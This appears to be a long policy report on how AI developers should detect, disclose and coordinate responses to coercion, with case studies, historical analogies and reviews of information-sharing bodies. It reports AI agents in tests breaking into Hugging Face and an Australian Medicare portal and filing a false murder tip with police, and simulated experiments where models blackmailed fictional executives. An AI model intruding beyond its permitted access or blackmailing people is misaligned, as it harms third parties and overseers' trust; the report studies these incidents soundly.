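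It makes sense to treat the two kinds of information separately. Companies can disclose how the gang got in under the normal rules for software flaws. For the threat itself, the informed companies should agree to end the embargo if the coercer goes public, the police make an arrest, or someone carries out the threat. They should also set a date, perhaps two weeks away, when it will end unless they all renew it. Otherwise the silence may last simply because nobody wants to be the first to break it.

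### Three incidents in 2026

Three incidents last summer show what causes delays. The AI agents demanded nothing, so the incidents were not extortion and are evidence only of how companies detect, attribute and disclose a problem.

| Incident | When it happened | Developer noticed | Developer told those affected | Public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | July 9–13 | July 19 | July 20 | July 16 from Hugging Face; July 21 from OpenAI |
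| Medicare portal breach | June 19 | By August 12 | September 10 | September 24 |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | July 18 | September 28 | October 7 | By October 9 |

Hugging Face disclosed the attack publicly within days. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company said it did not know which AI model was responsible. It had reported the attack to law enforcement, and it promised to contact anyone affected and advised users to replace their access tokens, which they could do without knowing who the attacker was.

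OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's technical report describes how the two companies then connected their findings. On July 20, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored online. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had seen the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The companies compared these details in less than a day. Common Dreams reported that OpenAI announced its role on July 21 and said it was sharing preliminary findings to help defenders.

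OpenAI concedes that early signals could have led to a faster response. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. On July 5 responders discovered that someone had taken over the company's copy of Artifactory, yet the hacking tests resumed two days later.

Notification took much longer in the Australian case. An OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system. OpenAI discovered this while reviewing old test runs after the Hugging Face breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails released in parliament, reports that OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at 2:42 a.m. on September 10. The email went to an address for tips from the public, and nobody at the agency read it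 for almost 36 hours. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) reports that officials were not confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing on September 22.

If that email had passed on a threat with a 72-hour deadline, the deadline would have expired on Sunday, September 13, before Services Australia began checking the report on Monday. A company should therefore know whom to phone in each government before any emergency.

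OpenAI said it had spent the month before the email "validating and investigating the facts" (ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told an Australian inquiry that "it is better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026)). After changing its practice, OpenAI told New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours (The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks*). Australia now plans to make immediate reporting compulsory (Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026)).

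An Anthropic model testing randomly chosen websites filled in a Philadelphia police form and claimed it might have information about an unsolved murder. The police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic noticed 72 days later, stopped the tests, and told the police nine days after that. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" unacceptable, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic's AI submitted a false tip-off about an unsolved murder*.

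Detection took 54 of the 83 days before OpenAI told Australia and 72 of the 81 days before Anthropic told Philadelphia. Most threatened companies would not have this delay, because a coercer has to contact its target. Detection could still be slow if, for example, an employee hides a blackmail attempt or an AI agent's threat sits unread in a developer's records.

Not knowing who is responsible is a weaker excuse for delay. Hugging Face warned its users without knowing who the attacker was. The Associated Press reported that Transluce, an AI research lab, told the Canadian government about failed attempts to hack Canada's national archives even though the lab could not confidently link them to OpenAI.

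A company's reluctance to disclose is harder to measure. OpenAI told Hugging Face about its role in the breach there within a day or so, but took 29 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. Hugging Face was already investigating and might well have identified OpenAI on its own, while nobody outside OpenAI seems to have known about the Medicare breach. The difference looks like reluctance, but it could also be because the Hugging Face breach was more serious and OpenAI found the Medicare one in a review of billions of test runs. A company facing blackmail over a secret has more to lose by talking, so it might wait longer.

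In the two later cases, nobody had agreed on who would speak first. Australian officials worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. Philadelphia's police published their account before Anthropic could publish its own, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*.

### A threat with a 72-hour deadline

Suppose an engineer at Developer A receives an email at 9 a.m. on a Monday. The sender claims to have 40,000 private conversations between users and A's model, and attaches 20 of them. The sender threatens to publish all 40,000 unless A switches off the filter that stops its model from helping with cyberattacks by 9 a.m. on Thursday. The sender also claims that A's two main rivals, B and C, have already agreed to switch off theirs.

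In the first hour, the engineer forwards the complete email to the security team and does not reply. The team saves the original and puts one manager in charge. From then on they discuss the threat by phone, in case the attacker can read the company's email.

By 11 a.m., staff have matched 18 of the 20 conversations to real users. One of those users is hiding from a violent former partner, and the conversation includes the user's address. A calls that user and the local police before anyone else. Its lawyer then calls an FBI agent whose number the company already has, asks whether other companies have reported the same sender, and says that A will contact B and C at 1 p.m. unless the FBI has a specific reason to wait.

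At 1 p.m., four hours in, A phones the heads of security at B and C and tells them that the call is red. It gives them the sender's address, the demand and the deadline, but not the conversations or its own plans. A lawyer listens in to keep the call within antitrust law. A makes the call because the email mentioned both companies, even though it will have revealed a weakness to its competitors for no benefit if they have received nothing.

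B finds its own version of the email by 3 p.m. It says that A has agreed, which A knows is false, and sets a deadline of Wednesday morning, a day before A's. The coercer may hope to get B to yield first and then use that to frighten A.

C's head of security has heard nothing, but she asks around and learns at 8 p.m. that a senior executive received the email on Saturday, told nobody, and planned to accept the demand that night. An hour later all three companies join a call, and each says it has not agreed to anything. The coercer's lie is now common knowledge among them. If A had waited until Tuesday to finish its investigation, C would already have given in.

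On Tuesday, investigators find that the attacker got in through a customer support tool that all three companies use. They notify the tool's maker, which tells every developer using the tool to replace their access keys. This notice is marked green and does not mention the demand. The FBI has traced the sender to a server in the Netherlands and gives Dutch police the server's address, but not the users' conversations.

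B's deadline passes at 9 a.m. on Wednesday, and B has not complied. B should immediately tell the others what happens next, because it is the best evidence A will get and A has only 24 hours left. If the coercer publishes some of B's conversations, A knows that the threat is serious. If nothing appears, the coercer may be bluffing or waiting until Thursday. A spends the 24 hours warning the users whose conversations it can identify, and makes its own decision about the filter. After Thursday's deadline, each company tells the others and the FBI what happened, including whether it complied.

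### When the coercer is the government

Now suppose the demand comes from an official in A's own government. The filter and the deadline are the same, but the penalty for refusing is losing every government contract.

A should first call an outside lawyer rather than the FBI, which belongs to the same government as the official. A report to the FBI could reach the official within the hour. The lawyer has to find out whether a secrecy order applies. If one does, A may be unable to call B and C, and may have to take its complaint to a court.

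A should also call the official's department through its public number and ask for the demand in writing, with the legal basis and the reason. An official who has the authority should be able to supply this by the evening, though some of the reason may be classified. The hurry may be justified. For example, the government may have learned of an imminent cyberattack and need the unfiltered model to find the weak points first. Then 72 hours might be generous, and A could offer the model to a small team of government experts without removing the filter for everyone.

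If the official won't explain, A needs help from people who do not report to that official. These might include legislators who oversee the department, its internal watchdog, and a judge who can issue an emergency order. Probably only the judge can act before Thursday.

A can still ask B and C whether they have received the same demand, but its lawyer should be even more careful than before, because the government making the demand also enforces antitrust law. A should now tell allied governments last. Telling a foreign state about a private dispute with A's own government could make A look disloyal, and could be a crime if the details are classified.

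The public may need to hear about a demand earlier when it comes from an elected government than when it comes from a criminal gang. A gang may enjoy publicity, but an elected government has to defend its demands to voters and courts. Anthropic's public refusal in February did not prevent the Pentagon from punishing it, but it let employees at rival companies respond before the deadline.

Going public can also ruin a quiet settlement. A could have a statement ready by Wednesday morning and hold it back while the talks could still succeed. But if A tells the official that it will publish unless he or she drops the demand, A is making a threat of its own.

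## Warning the public

A threat against an AI developer can harm people outside the company, such as users whose private conversations a gang has copied. A public warning may be the only way to reach them, but it also reaches the coercer, other criminals and the press. A company therefore needs to know the purpose of a warning before deciding what to include.

### Three reasons to go public

The simplest purpose of a public warning is to let people protect themselves. If a gang has stolen 40,000 users' conversations, the company should say which users are at risk, what the thieves could do with the material, and what users can do today.

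A company may also announce its refusal publicly to make it believable. The notice then has to state the demand and reject it in words that would be embarrassing to take back. Details about users don't make the refusal more believable, and the company should be sure of its decision before it publishes the notice.

The third purpose is to put pressure on the coercer, which requires naming them and giving evidence. This can work on an official, who may lose votes or allies, or on a rival company, which may lose customers, but it rarely works on an anonymous gang.

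Dario Amodei's public refusal of the Pentagon's terms in February 2026 served the second and third purposes. It did not ask users to do anything, which was reasonable because the dispute put none of their data at risk. A company that wants to serve all three purposes should publish separate notices, so that users looking for advice about passwords do not have to search for it in a long letter refusing a demand.

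### Panic

Disaster research gives little support to the fear of public panic that often leads officials to hold back warnings. In *Panic: Myth or Reality?* (2002), the sociologist Lee Clarke reviewed five decades of studies and concluded that people caught in floods, fires and earthquakes rarely lose control and more often help one another. Clarke and Chess argued in *Elites and Panic* (2008) that the fear of panic itself does harm when it leads officials to withhold information.

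Overreaction is a more realistic worry. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave. The advice covered a few thousand people, but an estimated 144,000 left. After days of contradictory statements, they didn't know whom to believe, so leaving was fairly sensible. The remedy is to say exactly who is at risk and who is not.

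Financial markets are a partial exception. In a bank run, each withdrawal makes waiting riskier for the other depositors, so depositors can act rationally and still ruin a sound bank. A developer whose warning might set off a run should give the bank and its regulator a few hours' notice to prepare a response.

### Copycats and coercers who want attention

In 1982 someone put cyanide into Tylenol capsules in Chicago-area shops, killing seven people. The maker, Johnson & Johnson, recalled about 31 million bottles. Over the next month the US Food and Drug Administration counted 270 reports of suspected product tampering and considered about 36 of them genuine. Publicity probably inspired some of those crimes and certainly produced many false reports.

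The poisoner in the 1982 Tylenol murders made no known demand, but James Lewis wrote to Johnson & Johnson asking for $1 million to "stop the killing". A court convicted Lewis of extortion, but nobody ever proved that he had poisoned anyone, so he may have known about the poisonings only from the news. An AI company that announces a threat should expect similar letters. It can prepare by keeping one detail of the original message secret, such as an odd phrase or a file name, to tell the real sender from an imitator.

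Johnson & Johnson still had good reason to warn the public, because people would otherwise have kept taking the capsules. The risk of copycats is a reason to leave the method and the sum demanded out of a warning, but rarely a reason to leave out the danger.

Some coercers want publicity for its own sake. In 1995 Theodore Kaczynski, whose bombs had killed three people, promised to stop killing if a major newspaper printed his 35,000-word manifesto. The Washington Post printed it, with the FBI's support. Kaczynski's brother recognized the ideas and the style, and the FBI arrested Kaczynski the next spring. Printing the manifesto meant giving in to a threat, which could have encouraged others, but Kaczynski's brother would not have seen the text otherwise.

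Other coercers use publicity to put pressure on their targets. In Japan in 1984 and 1985, a gang calling itself the Monster with 21 Faces extorted a series of food companies and mocked the police in letters to newspapers. It left poisoned sweets in shops with labels warning that they were poisoned. The companies would have gained nothing by keeping the threats secret, because the gang was already publicizing them.

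### Attackers and negotiations

A public warning that identifies a weakness also informs attackers. In software, attackers routinely compare an update with the previous version to find the flaw it repairs, then attack people who have not installed it. Software makers therefore usually publish the repair but withhold details of how to exploit the flaw. This works best when most people can install the repair quickly.

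Publicity can also disrupt a negotiation. A gang that has promised to keep stolen files secret has less leverage once the theft is public, and it may publish the files to save face. The news blackout on reporter David Rohde's kidnapping rested on a similar concern, that coverage would raise his value to his captors. Nobody can test whether blackouts work, since each kidnapping happens only once. Blackouts can also hide danger from people outside the negotiation. In late 2013, about 30 journalists were missing in Syria, and families or employers had asked for silence about many of them, so other reporters could not easily see how dangerous the country had become.

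Warning users often interferes less with a company's negotiations with extortionists than it might seem. The company can tell users that someone has copied their conversations without mentioning that it is bargaining with the thieves. If it has already decided not to pay, there is no negotiation to protect.

### False alarms

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared casualties from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false-alarm rates, allowing for differences such as the strength of the storm. Overall, about three in four tornado warnings were false alarms. Where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher (a fairly typical difference between areas), a tornado killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more.

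Issuing warnings more readily would have alerted people to more tornadoes, but Simmons and Sutter estimated that the extra false alarms would have caused about as many casualties as the extra warnings prevented. Issuing fewer warnings would not have reduced casualties either.

Dow and Cutter (1998) found a more hopeful result for hurricanes. In *Crying Wolf*, they surveyed South Carolina residents after two hurricanes that had prompted evacuation orders and then struck farther north. The false alarms had little influence on whether people planned to leave next time, perhaps because everyone could see that the hurricanes were real and had only just missed. The public usually can't see a threat against an AI company, so when nothing happens, the company should explain why it gave the warning and what it has learned since.

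False alarms mostly harm later users, who become less likely to follow a real warning. Suppose 60% of users follow a company's first warning, and each false alarm reduces that share by a tenth of its current value. After five false alarms, only about 35% will follow the sixth warning, which may be real. A false alarm can also damage other developers' reputations, since few users will remember which of three companies raised it a year earlier.

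### Political use

People in power can gain from frightening the public. Willer (2004), in *The Effects of Government-Issued Terror Warnings on Presidential Approval Ratings*, found that each American terrorism warning was associated with a rise of almost three percentage points in President George W. Bush's approval. This is only a correlation, but it shows why people might be suspicious of a warning's timing. Tom Ridge, the first secretary of homeland security, later wrote that two cabinet colleagues had urged him to raise the alert level just before the 2004 election. He did not raise it, and both colleagues denied having a political motive.

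In 2011 the United States replaced its color-coded terrorism alerts with notices that describe the threat and have an end date. Both changes make alerts harder to misuse, because politicians benefit most from alarms that are vague and open-ended. The same features would help with warnings from AI companies, which can also benefit from raising an alarm. For example, a developer that says its model is dangerous may be arguing for rules that would burden smaller rivals.

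### The Lockerbie notice

On December 5, 1988, an anonymous man telephoned the US embassy in Helsinki and said that someone would bomb a Pan Am flight from Frankfurt to the United States within two weeks. The Federal Aviation Administration sent a bulletin to airlines and embassies. The US embassy in Moscow posted a notice about the call for its staff and let them decide whether to change flights. Nobody told ordinary passengers. On December 21, a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103, which had begun in Frankfurt, over the Scottish town of Lockerbie. The bombing killed 259 people on board and 11 on the ground.

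Investigators later judged the call a hoax that had matched the bombing by coincidence. This supports the officials who had not wanted to publicize it, because a government that announced every such call would raise many false alarms. But the embassy had thought the call worth mentioning to its own staff. If the information could help a diplomat choose a flight, it is hard to see why a student going home for Christmas should not have had it too.

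A presidential commission concluded in 1990 that when the government notifies travelers of a threat, it should as a rule notify all of them. Congress then passed a law that allows officials to warn only selected travelers if the threat applies only to them. The State Department adopted a similar "no double standard" policy, under which security information it gives to official Americans abroad should also go to private Americans.

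These rules do not bind AI companies, but they suggest a good principle: a developer may first tell people who can stop a threat, but should tell everyone who can only protect themselves at the same time. The developer could still tell the police and its rivals before the public, or privately warn a user in particular danger. But it could not tell its executives to delete their own chats, or tip off its largest customers, before warning other users with the same exposure.

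The principle is harder to apply when an early warning helps a company protect others and also gives it a competitive advantage. A cloud provider that is warned early can protect millions of websites, but it can also protect itself before its competitors can. The fairest solution is to limit how the provider may use the information until the public is warned, and to keep that period short.

### Intelligence releases before the invasion of Ukraine

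In late 2021 Russia massed troops near Ukraine and demanded that NATO stop expanding. This was coercion between states, and the United States responded partly by publishing its intelligence. Using intelligence that officials had released, The Washington Post reported in early December that Russia was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops. In January American officials said Russia had sent operatives to stage an attack on its own side as a pretext for war. In February they described a plan for a fake video with actors and corpses, and told Americans in Ukraine to leave within two days.

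The releases did not stop Russia's invasion of Ukraine on February 24, 2022. They probably made it harder for Russia to blame Ukraine for starting the war, and they gave allied governments time to agree on sanctions. It is hard to say how much of this would have happened anyway.

Reporters were skeptical. When one asked for proof of the planned video, a State Department spokesman declined to give any because the evidence could have exposed a source. Many people also remembered the false claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003. People eventually believed the officials because they had made specific predictions, several of which came true within weeks. A company that can't publish its evidence could likewise state what the coercer says will happen, and when.

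Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, complained in January that the warnings were spreading panic and hurting the economy. He later said that telling Ukrainians to prepare for war would have cost the country $7 billion a month. The objection is serious because the people who issued the warnings would not have borne most of that cost. But Ukrainians who might have moved their families or stored food lost the chance to decide for themselves.

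### The cryptography warning of December 2026

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first and withheld their methods. Although the case did not involve extortion, it is the best recent example of warning the public while hiding the means of attack.

Cryptography lets two computers exchange secrets over a public network. It relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, so a faster way to solve one can weaken every system built on it. Newer "post-quantum" standards use different problems, chosen to resist future quantum computers.

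Anthropic had published earlier results that put no system in use at risk. Its July 2026 paper, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, described attacks on a proposed signature method and on a reduced version of a common cipher.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, that they were progressing much faster than expected. They had not cracked encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work, and the administration asked the companies to pause it. VandeHei could not establish whether all three did, but *NSA weighs restrictions on AI-powered cryptography research* (The Block, 2026), citing Reuters, reported that they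 had.

The secret was kept for months, and then rumors spread faster than explanations. In mid-November Anthropic gave outside cryptographers four papers on the mathematics of the post-quantum standards, which was separate work that posed no practical danger. On November 25 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that AI labs were almost certainly sitting on cryptographic discoveries. By the weekend, according to Eurasia Review's *When AI Makes News Faster Than Science Can Explain It*, people were speculating that AI had broken RSA-2048, a widely used cryptographic method. A cryptocurrency executive who said he had been briefed posted one paper's title in scrambled form, and others unscrambled it the next morning.

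Anthropic published the papers that evening, November 30. More than 20 cryptographers, who had formed a review group over the weekend, said the results fell far short of breaking the standards. Their assessment was correct but covered only those papers, and many readers reasonably took it to mean that the whole scare was over.

Two days later, the NSA told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography because AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting systems now in use. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) lists the steps it asked them to take, including making an inventory of their algorithms and deciding what to do with equipment they cannot update. The NSA wrote of a "significant threat", but on the same day it and two other agencies stated that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology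 companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the call to upgrade.

The two messages were compatible, since a weakness can be serious without being immediately usable by ordinary criminals. But they appeared in separate documents, and according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), even security experts struggled to judge the danger. A single page with one section for engineers and another for everyone else would have been clearer.

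Britain's National Cyber Security Centre communicated better with the public. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the agency's technology chief, confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and separate from Anthropic's papers. He would not name the algorithms, and said his agency had learned of the discovery through classified channels. But he said that people should not worry about their bank accounts, and that reputable services and devices with automatic updates would get the protection without users doing anything.

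On December 5 Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. The companies confirmed the discoveries, said they had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, and promised to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027. They would not publish their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries.

### What the secrecy achieved

The NSA's advice partly revealed which algorithms were weak, though it did not name them. It told operators to look for elliptic curves (a common basis for encryption) other than two large ones, and accepted RSA as a stopgap. In a post published the same day, *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) inferred that elliptic curves of the usual 256-bit size were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. He also concluded that the attack ran on ordinary computers.

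An intelligence agency in another country could have made the same inference just as fast. The secrecy may still have worked, because knowing which algorithm is weak is far from knowing how to break it. But once the advice has revealed the weak algorithms to experts, refusing to name them mainly keeps the information from less expert defenders, who in this case had to get it from Valsorda instead of the NSA.

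Delay also put messages at risk. The NSA warned that adversaries were already storing encrypted messages to read later, and no upgrade can protect a message that someone has already copied. The companies withheld the dates of their discoveries, so outsiders could not judge how long the public had waited. They may have a good reason, since the dates could help others estimate how hard the work was.

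People disagreed about whether the secrecy was responsible. Knodel (2026) argues in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that responsible communication sometimes means waiting. The mathematician Elliot Glazer, quoted in thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, thought that keeping Anthropic's papers secret for weeks had caused needless panic. Thezvi replies that critics blamed Anthropic for how others covered the papers and wrongly assumed that nothing else was going on. Glazer has a point about the harmless papers, which Anthropic could have published as soon as the review was done, but his complaint is much weaker for the discoveries that affected systems in use.

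The Block reports that Ethereum's co-founder, Vitalik Buterin, objected to having to make decisions based on "whisper networks". Lockerbie raised the same problem. Cloudflare, which protects many websites, was among the companies that knew more than they could say. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes its chief executive, Matthew Prince, as writing that "we were briefed on something", though he could not give all the details. Briefing Cloudflare was sensible because its upgrade protects other people. It is not publicly known whether anyone used such a briefing to protect only themselves.

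Bitcoin fell by more than 20% in a week. Some sellers may have read the NSA's advice correctly rather than panicked, because bitcoin itself depends on 256-bit elliptic curves. Elsewhere, people stayed calm. An American official assured the public that nobody needed to hoard food, though few people seem to have been worried about that.

Eurasia Review suggests a better model in the European Space Agency's updates on asteroid 2024 YR4. In February 2025 the agency put the chance that the asteroid would hit the Earth in 2032 at 2.8%. A week later, after more observations, it lowered the figure to 0.001%. Each estimate had a date and an explanation, so the change looked like progress rather than a mistake. Short, dated updates would also suit threats to AI companies, with separate lines for what the company knows, what it cannot say, and what people should do. Unlike an asteroid, however, a coercer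 may change course in response to the updates.

The cryptography case was also easier than most extortion. No coercer was waiting for a reaction, and a single upgrade would help everyone.

### Headlines about blackmail

Anthropic published the full method and results of the experiments in which AI models blackmailed fictional executives. That was right for research, but the news reached the public as a warning. The Decoder's headline was that Claude Opus 4 "blackmailed an engineer", and Fortune's gave a blackmail rate of up to 96%. Someone who read only the headlines could easily have believed that a real engineer had received a threat, or that AI office assistants blackmail people most of the time.

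There was also nothing useful those readers could do. In December, people could update their devices, or at least learn that their devices would update themselves, but after the blackmail stories a worried reader could only stop using AI or go on worrying. A company could have used the results to advise businesses not to let an AI agent both read private email and send messages without a person's approval. Research of this kind should begin by saying plainly that the events took place in a simulation, since many readers will see little else.

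### A test for a warning

Before warning the public, a company should ask whether people can do anything with the information, whether the threat is credible, and whether a warning would help the coercer.

| Situation | Can the public act? | Is it credible? | Does the coercer gain? | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gang has shown samples of users' conversations | Yes | Yes | A little | Warn affected users, then everyone |
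| An anonymous sender claims to have model weights but shows no proof | No | Not yet | Yes, attention | Tell the police and other developers |
| A foreign official threatens one engineer | No | Yes | Perhaps, by frightening others | Protect the engineer and brief staff |
| The developer's own government threatens a penalty unless it drops a safeguard | Yes, through voters and courts | Yes | Probably not | Publish if the law allows and talks have failed |

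The first question should matter most. If people can protect themselves from a credible threat, the company should warn them, even if the coercer will enjoy the attention. To limit that attention, the warning should leave out the coercer's name, message and demand. If people can't protect themselves, the company should go public only if doing so serves one of the other two purposes.

How credible a threat must be before a company warns the public should depend on what is at stake. A one-in-20 chance that a gang will publish users' addresses may justify a notice if the advice takes users five minutes to follow, but not if it tells them to move house. In the second case, the company should warn only those in physical danger until it knows whether the gang has the addresses.

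## Bodies that could coordinate the sharing

A threatened company may need to reach the police, its rivals and several governments within hours, without alerting the public. Calling each one separately is slow and reveals the company's name to everyone it calls. A coordinating body could make the calls instead. Nobody seems to have set one up for threats against AI developers, but about ten existing or planned bodies handle related information, and a few could take on this work.

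### Five jobs

The body would have to do five things:

1. **Take a confidential report at any hour.** Coercers choose their own deadlines. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty around the clock takes about five full-time staff.
2. **Check the report.** The staff would compare the sender's address and wording with earlier reports, and confirm that any sample of stolen data is real.
3. **Warn other targets without naming the source.**
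4. **Cross borders.** TeamPCP's victims included a French developer and an American one, and police arrested two alleged members in Australia.
5. **Keep working when the coercer is a government that belongs to the body.**

Hiding which member reported a demand is difficult in a small industry. If a body with six members announces that one of them has received a demand, each of the others has a one-in-five chance of guessing which. With 50 members the chance falls to one in 49, but far more members hear the warning. If each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 5% with five recipients and 39% with 49. A large body could keep both risks low by warning only the five members that the coercer is most likely to approach next, provided it doesn't explain how it chose them.

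### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum comes closest to doing these jobs within the industry. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 its member firms signed a voluntary agreement to share information about risks specific to frontier AI. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* limits the sharing to members and to three categories:

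- **Vulnerabilities**, meaning flaws that could compromise a model, such as jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its rules).
- **Threats**, meaning attempts to gain unauthorized access to a model or to manipulate it.
- **Capabilities of concern**, meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons or acting autonomously.

Some coercion attempts fit these categories. If a gang steals model weights and demands money, members can share its address and methods as a threat, because the gang has gained unauthorized access. A demand that the company switch off a safeguard is a doubtful case, because the company's own staff would make the change and nobody would gain unauthorized access. A member could still argue that the sender is manipulating the model through its developer. A threat to burn down an office and an official's demand for a contract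 clause fit none of the categories. If an AI model blackmails someone, that ability might count as a capability of concern, but only if it could cause large-scale harm.

The agreement also restricts how recipients may use the information. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses, including detecting attackers, preparing incident response plans and improving safeguards. The list does not include deciding whether to pay a gang or whether to refuse a customer's demand, though a threatened company needs help with these decisions. The members could add a fourth category for demands backed by threats, with its own permitted uses, if their antitrust lawyers agreed.

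It is hard to tell how well the agreement works. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* described the details of how it was implemented and used as unclear. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and that this had helped them make their models safer. The update gave no figures on how often or how quickly members shared this material.

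The Forum's agreement also covers only its members, so it gave OpenAI no channel to Mistral, a non-member, when TeamPCP's worm hit both companies in the same week of May 2026. The Forum intends to try sharing with other frontier developers and is exploring what it could share with governments.

### Sharing about copied models

The Forum's best-known use so far is against the copying of models. On April 6, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced that they would use it to share information about Chinese-linked efforts to copy their models through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. According to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), the three companies plan to detect such efforts together and report them publicly.

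The plan is good evidence that fierce competitors will help one another against a common attacker, although it concerns distillation rather than coercion. They would probably share news of extortion less readily than the plan suggests, because a company that has paid a ransom has much more to hide than one whose model has been copied.

The announcement also came late. OpenAI and Microsoft had accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of copying soon after it released its R1 model in January 2025, more than 14 months earlier. The companies may have been sharing information privately in the meantime, since the Forum's agreement dates from March 2025. A delay that long matters less for copying, which can continue for months, than for a threat with a three-day deadline. Developers therefore need to agree on a channel for reporting threats before a threat arrives.

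### Bodies in the US government

A developer under threat can turn to several federal offices. One is CISA, the cybersecurity agency, which takes reports of cyberattacks at any hour. In January 2025 it published a playbook that shows AI companies how to share information about incidents and vulnerabilities voluntarily, and explains what the agency may do with that information. About 150 specialists from government and industry helped to shape the playbook in two exercises, one hosted by Microsoft and one by the data company Scale AI. A ransom demand after a hack would fit the playbook well, but a foreign official's threat to an engineer's family would not. CISA also has fewer staff than it used to, and in February 2026 Cybersecurity Dive reported that the agency was trying to refill its "depleted ranks".

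The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI-ISAC, a center where companies would share information about threats to AI security. Existing ISACs each serve one sector, such as finance or water, so this would be the first for a technology. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, then CISA's head of cybersecurity, said that a draft memo was going through the government and that he knew of no launch date. According to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, officials did not want to duplicate what private groups already do. The center does not appear to have opened.

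The government moved much faster on software flaws. On June 2, 2026, President Trump ordered a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities that AI models discover, and the White House launched it six weeks later under the name Gold Eagle. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) calls it a "coordination group". AI developers, banks, utilities and others use it to avoid searching for the same flaws twice and to release fixes sooner. According to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, the Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon manage it, participation is voluntary, and it reports flaws to software makers through a platform at Carnegie Mellon University.

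Gold Eagle could handle information about the security flaw that a gang used to break in, but it has no obvious place to report the gang's demand. Gold (2026) reported in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* that the White House declined to name the companies involved, so a developer considering whether to describe a threat there could not be sure who would read it.

ANCHOR-CI, the framework CISA created in mid-2026 for meetings with industry, consists of advisory councils. Edwards (2026), in *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*, describes four types: for established sectors, for problems that affect several sectors, for industries that fit no single sector, and for regions. A council of the third type might suit AI developers. It could agree on procedures and keep a current list of whom to phone, but advisory councils are a poor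 way to handle an emergency. The framework's initial term is only two years, though the secretary of homeland security can extend it.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tests models and has voluntary agreements with developers. Chris Meserole, the Forum's director, told a House subcommittee that many frontier developers already have direct channels to the government, including to the center (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). The center's staff could judge whether a stolen file contains model weights. But each channel connects the government with only one company, so a warning sent through it does not automatically reach anyone else.

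It is not clear which of these offices is in charge. In October 2026, the White House announced an AI task force that leaves out CISA, and experts warned that this could hamper its work with operators of critical infrastructure (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing*). For now, a company threatened by criminals should probably call the FBI first, because it can investigate any kind of extortion, and CISA next if the threat involves a hack.

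### Bodies abroad

When an agent in its hacking test targeted real software maintainers, the UK's AISI showed that it can warn people quickly. It has technical staff and working relationships with the main developers, and it is not a regulator, so a company that confides in it does not risk a fine from the same office. However, it was responding to a problem caused by its own test, which is different from acting on information a company shared in confidence.

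AISI also belongs to an international network of similar institutes, whose founding members included the United States, the European Union, Japan and Kenya. The network mostly compares methods of testing models, and in late 2025 it renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It is not an emergency service, but its members know whom to call in one another's countries, which would help in an emergency.

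The EU AI Office receives reports of serious incidents under the AI Act. It is part of the European Commission, which can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that isn't sure whether it has broken the law will hesitate to call the office during an incident. The office would be better suited to receiving finished reports than requests for help.

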